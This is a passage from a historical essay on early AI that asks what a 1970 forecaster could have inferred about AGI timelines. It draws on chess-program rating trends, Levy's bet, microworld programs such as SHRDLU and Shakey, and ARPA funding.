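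Programs then began to play mostly against one another. Six entered the first American computer championship in 1970, although *The First Computer Chess Championship in the USA* notes that Mac Hack did not take part. A program from Northwestern University won that year and again in 1971 and 1972. These victories showed only that it was better than other programs. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote it, later said that it had played "low class C chess" and had been lucky, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*.

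Slate and Atkin rewrote the program in 1973. In January 1974 the new version, Chess 4.0, tied for third in a tournament with 50 people, and its score of 4.5 out of 6 corresponded to a rating of 1736 (Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*). But in March 1974 Berliner wrote that programs had gained almost nothing on the human scale since 1968, and that none had held a stable rating above Class C.

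### Extending the line to the world champion

Garry Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. His rating is a convenient target, although a forecaster in 1970 would have had to use the ratings of that era's champions.

There was some reason to expect ratings to rise steadily. If computers get faster by a constant factor each year, search depth should increase steadily, even with the combinatorial explosion. Nobody in 1970 knew whether equal gains in depth would bring equal gains in rating, but a straight line was a reasonable first guess.

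Take 800 in 1957 and 1440 in 1967. The gain is 640 points in ten years, or 64 a year. The remaining 1,355 points would take another 21 years, so a program would reach champion level in 1988. Other readings of the same record give very different dates:

| First point | Second point | Points gained per year | Year the line reaches 2795 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in 1957 | 1239 in 1967 | 44 | 2002 |
| 800 in 1957 | 1440 in 1967 | 64 | 1988 |
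| 800 in 1957 | 1523 in 1967 | 72 | 1985 |
| 1000 in 1957 | 1239 in 1967 | 24 | 2032 |
| 800 in 1957 | 1736 in 1974 | 55 | 1993 |
| 1440 in 1967 | 1736 in 1974 | 42 | 1999 |
| 1440 in 1967 | 1600 in 1974 | 23 | 2026 |

The first four rows use only two programs, both of which existed by 1970, yet their answers span 47 years. The rating for one of the programs is a later guess. The 1000 in the fourth row is an equally defensible guess, since AI Impacts found that people commonly rated the machines of the 1950s and 1960s between 800 and 1200. Someone who instead extrapolated Mac Hack's rise from 1239 to 1440 within about a year could have expected a computer champion by about 1974.

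Four more years of results hardly narrowed the range. Chess 4.0's rating of 1736 came from only six games. Losing one of the games it won would have lowered the rating by about 130 points and moved the forecast in the sixth row from 1999 to about 2025. The last row uses 1600, Berliner's later estimate for the early Northwestern programs, and also gives a date near 2025. Berliner's view in 1974 that progress had stopped, taken literally, gives no date.

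Several of these lines come close to 1997, but nothing known in 1970 showed that they were the right ones. The exercise would still have been useful, because it gave little support to Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer champion within ten years, which had already failed, and made the 1980s or later a more sensible guess than the 1970s.

The same method worked much better with a longer record. Berliner (1988), in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, calculated that the best programs had gained about 45 rating points a year since Mac Hack. If that continued, he expected a computer world champion by 1998. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, a year earlier than he expected, though AI Impacts points out that one match did not prove it the stronger player overall. By the ratings AI Impacts uses, the best program did not overtake the best human until 2006.

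### Levy's bet

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy and the British AI researcher Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. The bet is a useful record of opinion because it had a deadline, a clear test and money at stake. It is weaker evidence of how confident anyone was, because at equal stakes each side needed only to think it had a better than even chance of winning.

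Judging by the ratings, Levy was likely to win his bet. The four lines based on programs from before 1970 give the best program of 1978 a rating anywhere from about 1500 to 2320, and only the steepest passes 2200, where master level begins. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7. Berliner rated the previous version at about 1900, running on a much faster computer than the early Northwestern programs had used. Two leaders of the field had therefore been too optimistic about the one task on which anyone could measure progress against people, and they could have seen this from a crude calculation using published results.

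### Chess as a proxy for general intelligence

Many early researchers cared when a computer would become chess champion because they thought building one would require understanding intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which describes the young researchers' faith that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. They believed a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them.

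The argument was that no computer could examine every line of play, because of the combinatorial explosion, so a strong program would need something like a master's judgement about which moves to consider. Whatever produced this judgement would then work on other problems. In 1967 Samuel still held a version of the first view, writing that the only practical approach was to develop rules of thumb that tended to imitate human behaviour.

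The second step was open to doubt even then. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that some brilliant people play mediocre chess. In his 1959 paper, Samuel listed a definite goal and known rules among the features that made checkers suitable for his research, and he acknowledged that many economically important problems lack known rules.

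The first step was also wrong. Until 1973, the Northwestern program used a rough plausibility test to select a few moves to study further. Chess 4.0 dropped this test and examined every legal move to a limited depth. Slate and Atkin called the new method "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", but it suited faster computers, and later versions of the program dominated computer chess for most of the 1970s.

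In his thesis, Berliner had drawn the opposite lesson from the stagnation of those years. He argued that the standard design was near its limit, partly because of what he called the horizon effect. A program that searches only five moves ahead cannot detect a loss on the sixth, so it may make pointless sacrifices that delay an unavoidable loss beyond the fifth move, and count the loss as avoided. Berliner's own program used chess concepts to search more selectively. It solved some problems that were too deep for its rivals, but he admitted that it did not play a good complete game.

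The flaw he identified was real, but it did much less harm as machines got faster. Belle, a special-purpose chess computer built at Bell Labs in 1980, eventually reached a rating of 2203. Berliner's later machine, Hitech, reached 2405 in 1988 with special hardware and extensive chess knowledge. In 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while a human player examines about two, according to Schaeffer. Chess knowledge still helped, but a program could beat the world champion without being as selective as a person about which moves to consider. Deep Blue's skill was of no use outside chess.

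Samuel's work on learning outlasted the belief that chess was the key to intelligence. In 2017 the program AlphaZero mastered both chess and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning method. It learned by playing against itself, as Samuel's Alpha and Beta had in 1959. It also worked out for itself which features of a position mattered, something Samuel never got his program to do.

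## SHRDLU, Shakey and other programs for simplified worlds

Games and formal logic have rules that a programmer can write down in full, but everyday objects and ordinary English do not. Researchers who wanted programs to handle them therefore began with microworlds, which are simplified settings, such as a table of blocks, for building and testing a program. Microworlds produced the most admired demonstrations of the period, but these were hard to judge because a visitor might be unable to tell a general method from one fitted by hand to the demonstration.

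### ANALOGY, STUDENT and ELIZA

Three MIT programs of the mid-1960s seemed to reason or converse, but they worked in very different ways. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY answered a type of intelligence-test question: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these? The program described each drawing as a set of shapes with relations such as "inside" and "above". It then worked out a rule that turned A into B and chose the answer that could be produced from C while keeping as much of that rule as possible. A person had to enter the drawings as lists of lines and curves, so the program did not have to interpret pictures.

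Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert led the laboratory where much of this work took place. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) reported that Patrick Winston's newer program, which learned descriptions, had solved some of Evans's problems with little modification. This was better evidence of a general method than ANALOGY's success, since Evans had built ANALOGY for the test.

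Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example where the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown and turned words such as "twice" and "square" into operations. Twenty percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and the answer is 162. The program could only turn certain phrases into equations and had no information about shops, so it could not have connected "buy" with "customers" if the problem had asked how many people buy things from Tom.

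Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA did even less analysis. It imitated a psychiatrist by matching the user's sentence to a pattern and filling in a stock reply. If someone typed "I am very lonely", it asked how long they had been very lonely. The same rule turned "I am therefore I think" into "How long have you been therefore you think". Any mention of a mother could prompt a request to hear about the user's family, even if the user meant the mother of a prince in a story. People expect a psychiatrist to answer indirectly, so they supplied connections the program had not made.

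Weizenbaum published how ELIZA worked in 1966, so the 1970 forecaster had no reason to count it as progress towards AGI. It was a useful warning that a sensible reply is little evidence of how a program produced it.

### SHRDLU's table of blocks

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (Winograd, 1971), Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at MIT, describes SHRDLU, a program designed to use information about its subject to interpret what people typed. Its world was a table with a box, several blocks and pyramids, and a robot arm, all simulated on a screen. SHRDLU started with a complete list of the objects' shapes, sizes, colours and positions, so it needed no vision. It had a vocabulary of 200 words and took between 5 and 20 seconds to analyse a sentence and respond.

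Within this small world, SHRDLU could carry out orders, answer questions about the scene or earlier events, and accept definitions of new words. After Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program could check whether the table held any steeples and then build one.

The first request in the published dialogue was to pick up a big red block, which had a green block on top of it. SHRDLU looked up each word in its dictionary and passed the sentence to its grammar, which was itself a program. The verb at the beginning marked the sentence as a command. Another routine then looked for a noun group, a phrase that describes an object. It checked for a word such as "a" or "the", then a number if there was one, then adjectives, then a noun, as in "a big red block".

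The next step was to turn the phrase into a procedure. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explains this with a similar phrase, "a red cube which supports a pyramid". For the big red block, the procedure amounts to this:

1. Find an object that is a block.
2. Check that it is red.
3. Check that it is big.
4. If it fails either check, go back and try another object.

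Because the user typed "a", any object that passed would do. The word "the" called a different routine, which looked for the particular object that the user could reasonably have in mind. The second request was to grasp "the pyramid", but the scene contained three, so SHRDLU replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. It accepted the same phrase in the fifth request because one of its own answers had by then mentioned a particular pyramid.

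"Pick up" had a procedure too. For a single object it meant grasping the object and raising the hand, while for "all of your toys" it meant putting them away in the box. SHRDLU now had a goal, which led to a series of smaller ones:

- To pick up the red block, clear its top.
- To clear its top, get rid of the green block.
- To get rid of the green block, put it on the table.
- To put it on the table, find a large enough space and move the hand there.

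With the green block out of the way, SHRDLU checked the red block again, found nothing on top, lifted it and printed "OK".

Like the General Problem Solver, SHRDLU worked backwards through subgoals. It did so with PLANNER, a programming language designed by Carl Hewitt at MIT, which let programmers include advice on how to reach a goal in the procedure for that goal. Winograd used PLANNER to describe the table of blocks. The advice controlled the combinatorial explosion by greatly reducing the search, but only because a person had already worked out how to clear a block or put one down.

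SHRDLU's most striking answers also came from its stored goals. It answered "why" questions about its actions by describing the goal one step up the list, and "how" questions by looking one step down. When asked repeatedly why it had moved a pyramid, its reasons went from clearing a cube to building a stack and finally to "because you asked me to". But SHRDLU could not examine the procedures themselves. When asked whether one pyramid can support another, it answered that it didn't know, and when asked to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

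SHRDLU's best feature was that it combined grammar with facts about the scene. The request to put "the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can be read in two ways. SHRDLU first took "the blue pyramid on the block" as the thing to move. It checked the scene and found no such pyramid, so it rejected that reading and looked for a block in the box to put the pyramid on. ELIZA had nothing comparable, and neither did programs that parsed a whole sentence before interpreting it.

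### The dialogue and its date

In their proposal to ARPA, Minsky and Papert printed a version of the conversation that made SHRDLU famous, but warned that it "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation". The conversation used most of the program's vocabulary, and they did not expect SHRDLU to do as well if the user changed the subject. The program could not even discuss how the faces and edges of its blocks were related.

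The dialogue also differs between versions. Some requests come in a different order in the thesis, where the program finds three large blocks behind a pyramid instead of the two in the earlier version. Winograd therefore probably ran the conversation more than once and selected what to print. This was not dishonest, since the purpose was to illustrate the program's features. But 40 or so well-chosen exchanges don't show how often the program failed, so they were less useful to a forecaster judging reliability than the test score of James Slagle's calculus program.

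SHRDLU appeared right at the 1970 forecaster's cut-off. The earlier dialogue is dated 4 July 1970, Winograd submitted the thesis on 24 August, and Minsky and Papert's proposal is dated December. MIT issued the revised thesis as a report early in 1971, and a psychology journal devoted a whole issue to it in 1972. Someone with contacts at MIT or ARPA could have seen the dialogue before the end of 1970, but most outsiders could not. It seems fair to let the forecaster use the demonstration, the short description in the proposal and the warning printed with it, but not the full explanation or the acclaim that followed.

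### Shakey

SHRDLU's simulated hand never dropped anything, but Shakey, a robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California from 1966 to 1972, had to work with a physical body. It had wheels, a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and it communicated by radio with a computer elsewhere.

SRI used simplified real rooms for its robot Shakey instead of a simulation. The rooms contained a few large, plain boxes and wedges, and had dark baseboards that helped Shakey's camera find where the walls met the floor. A typical task was to find a box and push it somewhere else.

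In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of SRI published STRIPS, the planner now most closely associated with Shakey. For every action, a programmer listed the conditions it required, the facts it made true and the facts it made false. Two simplified actions show the idea:

| Action | Conditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from room A to room B | The robot is at an open door between them | The robot is in room B | The robot is in room A |
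| Push the box to a new place | The robot is beside the box, in the same room as the new place | The box is at the new place | The box is at the old place |

STRIPS assumed that anything not on these lists stayed the same, so it did not have to prove after every move that the walls and the other boxes were still where they had been. It used means-ends analysis, taken from the General Problem Solver, to choose actions that would bring the goal nearer, and resolution to check whether the conditions for those actions held. For example, if an action required the robot to be beside a box in room B and the robot was in room A, STRIPS first planned a trip through the door.

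This made STRIPS more reusable than a program written for one task, because the same planner could work with a different list of actions. But it was slow, taking a minute or more of computing to plan even a task as short as pushing three boxes together, and longer plans brought the usual growth in possibilities. The 1970 forecaster could have known about the robot but not about this planner.

Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors", according to the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, but a 1970 article in *Life* magazine described it hurrying from office to office. Other labs had similar difficulties. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that working vision systems needed scenes made of very simple objects, with few shadows or reflections. Handling a desk littered with books, pens and telephones was still a goal. One MIT program was very good at separating a drawing of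 overlapping solids into objects, but it often failed on a wall of neatly stacked blocks.

### The case for microworlds

Minsky and Papert knew about these limits and still defended microworlds. In one of their examples, an engineer learns from a false model, which assumes that a machine has perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations give an absurd result, infinite resistance to vibration at one frequency. The engineer recognises this as a sign that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency, adds friction to the model, and studies that range more closely.

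Minsky and Papert argued that everyday thinking also relies on many small models that would be false if taken literally. On this view, microworlds were components of a general intelligence as well as convenient places to test programs. Such an intelligence would contain a large collection of them, with SHRDLU's blocks among the first, along with some way of choosing between them and correcting their errors.

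Their argument also explained why a better grammar would not be enough. In a children's fable, a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it will drop its meat. A child can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. Retelling the story in the simplest possible English does not help a program answer, because the program still lacks the idea that people say things for reasons other than telling the truth. In another story, a girl, Janet, tells a boy that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. To follow this, a program needs a model of bargaining, and a simpler copy of that model inside its model of the boy.

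Minsky and Papert wrote that AI was already quite advanced by human standards on "toy" problems, but hardly approached the competence of a small child when a problem involved time, space or people's desires. They were still convinced that a powerful intelligence would need fewer than a million statements to find its way around the real world. They expected collecting these statements to take many years and thought the work should wait until researchers had convincing prototypes.

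This is a reasonable research plan, but it assumes that the list of necessary facts stops growing at a manageable size, and that separate models can work together without someone writing special instructions for each combination. No program had tested either assumption by 1970. If a person could write one statement every five minutes, a million would take about 40 working years, which a large laboratory could manage. But a million statements form about 500 billion pairs, and if even a tiny fraction of those needed individual attention, the estimate would be far too low. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already questioned whether early successes of this kind were first steps towards the goal.

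### Attempts to go further

Later evidence went against the optimistic version of the plan. The MIT laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* observed that many research centres had declined after an apparently successful experiment, because nobody understood the principles behind its performance and so nobody saw its limits. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* included plans to make SHRDLU a more powerful problem solver and to take vision outside the world of blocks.

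Winograd was among the first to explain what SHRDLU lacked. In his 1973 article he considered the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, "it" means the table, because nobody repairs a broken bottle with tools. If the speaker has asked for furniture polish, "it" means the bottle, because polishing a broken table would be silly. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU made only the most primitive use of this kind of reasoning about a speaker's goals. This limitation is more serious than a failure to parse unusual sentences, because his examples are ordinary.

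In his lectures of March 1974, Winograd said that he would do many things in SHRDLU very differently. He described the systems of the time as brittle, because one wrong word or missing fact could make them fail completely where a person would have guessed what was meant. He still expected significantly better programs within a few years, but most work at the time was on separate components that researchers hoped to combine later.

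*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later said the dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably even with its blocks. This criticism is more damaging than the failure to extend SHRDLU beyond the blocks world, because it means the program did not fully work even in its microworld. SHRDLU was therefore weak evidence even for the claim that a small subject could be finished before moving on to a larger one.

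Researchers had some success with narrow subjects outside the toy worlds. William Woods's LUNAR, developed between 1967 and 1972, answered typed questions about the chemistry of rocks that astronauts had brought back from the moon. The data were real, and NASA had not collected them to suit the program. But LUNAR handled only a few kinds of fact about each rock, and all its answers came from a database that people had prepared in advance. These separate successes with moon rocks and toy blocks did not produce a program that could discuss both subjects, let alone learn a third unaided.

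The closest thing to a direct test of the million-statement estimate was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1983 to give a program enough everyday knowledge to go on learning by reading. He estimated that the initial work would take about 2,000 person-years. According to Communications of the ACM, the collection grew to 30 million rules, but Lenat's grand vision did not materialise, partly because building a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible. A Cyc rule may not be the same size as one of Minsky and Papert's statements, but the result is hard to reconcile with their confidence that a million would be enough.

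In 1976 Drew McDermott, a researcher who had written a report on language understanding at MIT, criticised his own field's habits. Muehlhauser quotes his remark that AI had "always been on the border of respectability". McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the practice of naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes they have. He suggested giving a routine called UNDERSTAND a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

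This criticism applies to published descriptions of SHRDLU as well as to its code. In a 1973 article, Winograd noted that he had replaced some of the program's symbols with more readable names for publication. One routine he described, GET-RID-OF, tries to put an object on the table. The name suggests an attitude towards the object that the routine does not contain.

### What a visitor could have asked in 1970

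A visitor could have removed the suggestive names without McDermott's essay and asked for a better test without any later evidence. The most useful request would have been to let someone else type. Winograd's own standard was that a person who knew nothing about the system should be able to enter any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect to be understood. Ten strangers could each have written ten sentences from the list of 200 words, and the visitor could have counted the failures. Given what Winograd later said about the program's reliability, the score would probably have been disappointing. Unlike the dialogue, it would also have given later programs a figure to beat.

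Next, the visitor could have asked for a small addition to the world, such as a piece of string or a cup of water. Blocks keep their shape and stay where the hand puts them, while string bends and water spills. If adding a cup took an afternoon, the method was flexible, but if it meant rewriting the procedures for grasping, moving and supporting, much of the apparent understanding consisted of facts about rigid blocks. The visitor could have tested Shakey the same way by bringing in an ordinary chair or repainting the baseboards.

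Measuring the running time with twice as many objects would also have been useful, because a single demonstration cannot show how the time grows. A few seconds for a sentence, or a minute for a plan, was acceptable in a research program. But a method whose time doubles when the number of objects doubles has much better prospects than one whose time is multiplied by a hundred.

The hardest question was how much of SHRDLU would still work if the subject changed completely. Winograd's answer was partly encouraging: he reported that the language programs did not depend on blocks and that people had already adapted them to other uses. A visitor should have asked to see one of these adaptations and asked how long it took.

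SHRDLU's use of memory gives a rough idea of the work involved. According to Winograd, its general rules for English grammar and meaning occupied about 22,500 units of computer memory. Its knowledge of its subject, a table of toy blocks, occupied another 16,500 including the dictionary, or nearly three-quarters as much. The grammar could be reused for a new subject, but a person would have had to write most of the rest again.

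## ARPA money and the growth of the field

ARPA funded the laboratories that built SHRDLU and Shakey. A forecaster could have taken its budgets as evidence that officials who knew the laboratories well thought highly of their work. The strength of that evidence depends on how ARPA chose what to fund, and even the amounts it spent are hard to establish.

### What ARPA and others spent

AI research was cheap at first. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth project, and the Air Force and Navy paid for most of Newell and Simon's early work. McCarthy and Minsky started their group at MIT in 1957 after the head of a military-funded laboratory verbally promised them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing.

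Funding grew after 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He wanted people and computers to work closely together, and he argued that AI was a key to better military command systems. In 1963 IPTO started Project MAC at MIT. The project focused on time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at once, but it also supported Minsky's group.

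McCarthy moved to Stanford at about the same time, and ARPA made Stanford the third main centre after MIT and Carnegie. By early 1968 Stanford's AI project had just over 100 people, about half of them funded by ARPA. SRI opened its own AI centre in 1966. Newell later wrote that support like ARPA's "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

The table gives the main sums reported by the National Research Council and in *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (McCarthy, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1973). The 2026 values are rough conversions based on US consumer prices.

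| Item | Period | Amount at the time | In 2026 dollars | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth grant | 1955 | $7,500 | $90,000 | AI |
| IPTO budget | 1962 | $9 million | $100 million | All computing |
| IPTO budget | 1965 | $15 million | $160 million | All computing |
| IPTO budget | 1970 | $23 million | $200 million | All computing |
| Project MAC | 1963–70 | $25 million | $250 million | Mostly time-sharing, some AI |
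| Speech Understanding Research | Five years from 1971 | $15 million | $110 million | AI |
| Stanford's request for AI and heuristic programming | 1973–75 | $1.45 million a year | $11 million a year | AI |

IPTO also paid for computer networks and graphics, so its budget is only an upper limit on its AI spending. Even figures for a single project are hard to reconcile. The National Research Council reports that Project MAC gave about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget to AI, or nearly $800,000 a year, but also that MIT's AI laboratory received $1 million through the project, apparently in total. At the annual rate, spending would have reached $1 million in about 16 months. The two figures may cover different groups or periods. The Council's year-by-year table of federal spending on AI begins only in 1984.

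People close to the programme had no firm total for ARPA's spending on AI. Two estimates from 1975 put it at more than $35 million and more than $50 million since the early 1960s, or roughly $300 million and $400 million in 2026 dollars. That is $3 million to $4 million a year at the prices of the time. The SAGE air defence system, which the Air Force finished deploying in 1963, cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. AI was a small item in the military budget, and an official could approve it without believing that human-level machines were near.

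IPTO's budget roughly doubled between 1962 and 1970 after inflation, rising about 60% in the first three years but only about 25% in the next five. A forecaster with these figures in 1970 would have seen steady support for computing, but no acceleration. The figures do not show whether AI's share was rising or falling.

### How ARPA chose what to fund

The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, asked outside scientists to judge proposals, while IPTO relied on its own staff. An IPTO programme manager's idea usually needed approval only from the directors of IPTO and ARPA, and in the early years ARPA's director spent most of his time on missile defence. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, credits the office's success to quick approvals and the unusual freedom it gave its staff.

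Project MAC is the clearest example. Licklider worked on the proposal with Robert Fano, a former colleague at MIT. According to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he then apparently reviewed it alone and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. Licklider left ARPA in 1964, spent a period at IBM, then returned to MIT and later ran the project.

Once a laboratory had its grant, ARPA asked for little in return. Newell recalled of the 1960s, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Researchers described their plans to ARPA only in general terms. Funding also tended to move with researchers. When Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, moved from Berkeley to Stanford in January 1965, his ARPA funding continued without a break.

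These arrangements look improper by later standards, but they worked well for computing as a whole. IPTO's money helped produce time-sharing, computer graphics and the network that grew into the internet. Roland found few complaints of favouritism, even from researchers outside ARPA's circle, and suggests that the people involved cared more about advancing their field than getting rich.

### Independent evidence or an echo

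ARPA's officials knew things that an outside forecaster did not. Many had done research in the fields they funded. They visited laboratories and held yearly meetings where their researchers presented and debated results. If they had compared AI with other projects and cut its funding when the results were disappointing, its continued funding would have been good evidence of progress.

IPTO's managers said they were ruthless about dropping failing projects, but there is little sign that they treated AI this way in the 1960s. Roland writes that AI produced results more slowly than time-sharing, graphics or networking, and that the office "kept faith with the field nonetheless". If officials would have renewed the grants whether or not the results were good, the renewals are weak evidence that the results were good.

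ARPA also looked for risky projects. It left small improvements to the armed services and wanted ideas that might make a tenfold difference, knowing that most would fail. An official with this policy could sensibly fund AI while giving it a 5% or 10% chance of great success, so a forecaster could not infer from the grant that the official expected it to succeed.

The officials' information came largely from the people they were paying. *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), a report on ARPA's support for the field, criticises what it calls the "look ma, no hands" school of AI. Researchers in this school made a computer do something no computer had done before and reported the success, without trying to learn anything that would apply to other tasks. An official who relied on such reports would have learned that programs could do new things, but not whether the methods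 would work on other tasks.

In January 1973, McCarthy and colleagues told ARPA that after two more years of work the AI problem "still won't be conclusively solved". They compared its difficulty to that of physics, chemistry or biology and warned that decisive results would come slowly and require genius. They made firmer promises about narrower work, such as preparing for factory stations that could assemble and inspect parts. ARPA could therefore keep paying for AI without anyone promising human-level machines by a particular date. This makes the grants look less like the product of hype, but also weaker as evidence about when AGI would arrive.

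The best evidence that some officials relied too heavily on insiders is a speech recognition project at IPTO. Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 words of continuous speech from anyone. A National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories advised against the project, but Roberts went ahead in 1971. Pierce had published an angry letter in 1969 attacking people who believed that flexible speech recognition was possible.

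### Speech Understanding Research

Roberts's Speech Understanding Research project was unusual because it had a measurable goal. His advisers reduced the target to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. They included Newell, whose university then became one of the main contractors. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for another five if all went well.

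Five years later, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, and the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. SRI and another contractor had built a fourth together, but nobody tested it. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goal and may have beaten it. But the organisers had not settled the details of the tests in advance, and people argued about whether the results counted. DARPA, as the agency had been called since 1972, ended the programme without running the second five years.

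The National Research Council quotes Licklider as later saying that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a device impressive enough to save it. Roland, by contrast, says that the agency cut speech research because the research missed its benchmarks. Both accounts suggest that a numerical target is much less useful if nobody agrees beforehand how to measure it. When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests first, and successful techniques then spread quickly between groups.

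### A growing field

Membership in the field's special interest group, SIGART, was another sign of growth. AI enthusiasts in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, formed the group in 1966. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Membership therefore grew by about 19% a year from 1969 to 1973 and about 23% a year from then until mid-1978.

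The forecaster in 1970 could have known only the beginning of this series, when SIGART had roughly 600 members. AI was also still marginal in universities. The ACM's first model curriculum, published in 1968, listed 22 undergraduate courses, one of them on AI. It recommended the course only for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory. According to the curriculum, the course was "essentially descriptive", so a teacher might simply survey what various programs had achieved.

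SIGART's later growth rate was almost the same as that of computer science degrees in the United States. Communications of the ACM reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART did grow faster than the ACM as a whole, which grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. But much of SIGART's growth may have come from the supply of new computer scientists rather than from anything AI programs had done.

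Joining SIGART also showed interest in AI rather than a belief that AGI was near. Some members worked in other fields and thought AI research might be useful to them. The core of the field stayed small. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, but five of the nine invited papers came from Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and two of Simon's former students.

### Was there a first AI winter?

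In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh argues that AI had no winter from 1974 to 1980, and first points to SIGART's growth in those years. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books throughout the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, which many people remember as a golden age. Haigh suggests that the idea of a general winter comes from a few elite laboratories, whose members felt any cuts most deeply and were most likely to write memoirs and give speeches.

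Those laboratories were under political pressure because opposition to the Vietnam War had made Congress suspicious of military influence on universities. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a military function. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, which would be too late for the 1970 forecaster to have known about it, but the National Research Council places it in the defence authorisation act for 1970. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, although the Defense Department kept many of the changes it had made to comply.

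At first the effect was mostly on paperwork. Roberts recalled that IPTO began to emphasise AI's possible uses rather than its theory in its submissions to Congress. Funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the National Research Council, but officials wanted more progress reports and more tangible results. The British Lighthill report of 1973 added to the pressure, and the agency moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI.

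The harder change came in 1975, when a new director, George Heilmeier, required researchers to say how they would measure success and what they would achieve by when. He cut basic AI research in favour of military applications. Basic research had received about 60% of IPTO's money around 1970 but received 42% in the 1980 budget, with the rest going to applied work. IPTO's total budget stayed flat during his two years, while consumer prices rose by about 13%. Roland calls this part of the story "AI Autumn".

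The two accounts are compatible because Haigh counts people and published words, while the histories of DARPA follow money at a few institutions. Haigh presents the SIGART count as only a first step towards a fuller analysis, and neither it nor the word count shows how much AI researchers had to spend. Still, the field did not collapse, since its main membership group nearly tripled in five years. "Winter" fairly describes how the period felt to some people who had grown used to ARPA's generosity, but it is misleading for AI as a whole.

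If Haigh is right, the size of the field is a poor guide to how close it is to AGI. SIGART's membership grew a little faster after 1973 than before, although by then the limits of the 1960s programs were much better known. The funding cuts are also an unreliable guide, because much of the pressure for them came from the Vietnam War and a change of management. The Mansfield Amendment was a political decision by Congress, so it was not a good reason to lengthen an AGI timeline.

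### What the money was worth as evidence in 1970

ARPA's support was better evidence of effort than of success. More money meant more researchers and faster computers, which gave the field more chances to find something important. If each 1% increase in accumulated research counts as one try, as in one version of Davidson's model, a field growing at 19% a year makes about 18 tries a year. A forecaster could therefore have shortened a timeline somewhat because many people were now working on the problem, but should not have shortened it again by assuming that ARPA's officials knew the work was going well.

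Customers could have provided a more independent judgement, but AI had almost none. ARPA funded both AI and time-sharing through Project MAC, without outside review of either, but only time-sharing attracted many customers. By 1967, 20 firms were competing to sell time-shared computing to businesses, in a market worth about $20 million a year, or $200 million in 2026 dollars. AI researchers had produced some widely useful tools, including McCarthy's programming language LISP, but these did not show that machines were approaching human ability.

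Bell Laboratories and IBM gave the Dartmouth proposal much of its credibility, and IBM employed both Samuel and Gelernter. But in an internal report from about 1960, IBM staff argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company's interest cooled. Outsiders could not have read that report, but by 1970 they could see that IBM, the world's largest computer maker, was not selling intelligent machines. This was probably the most informative financial fact available to them, since IBM had the money, the computers and early access to the ideas.

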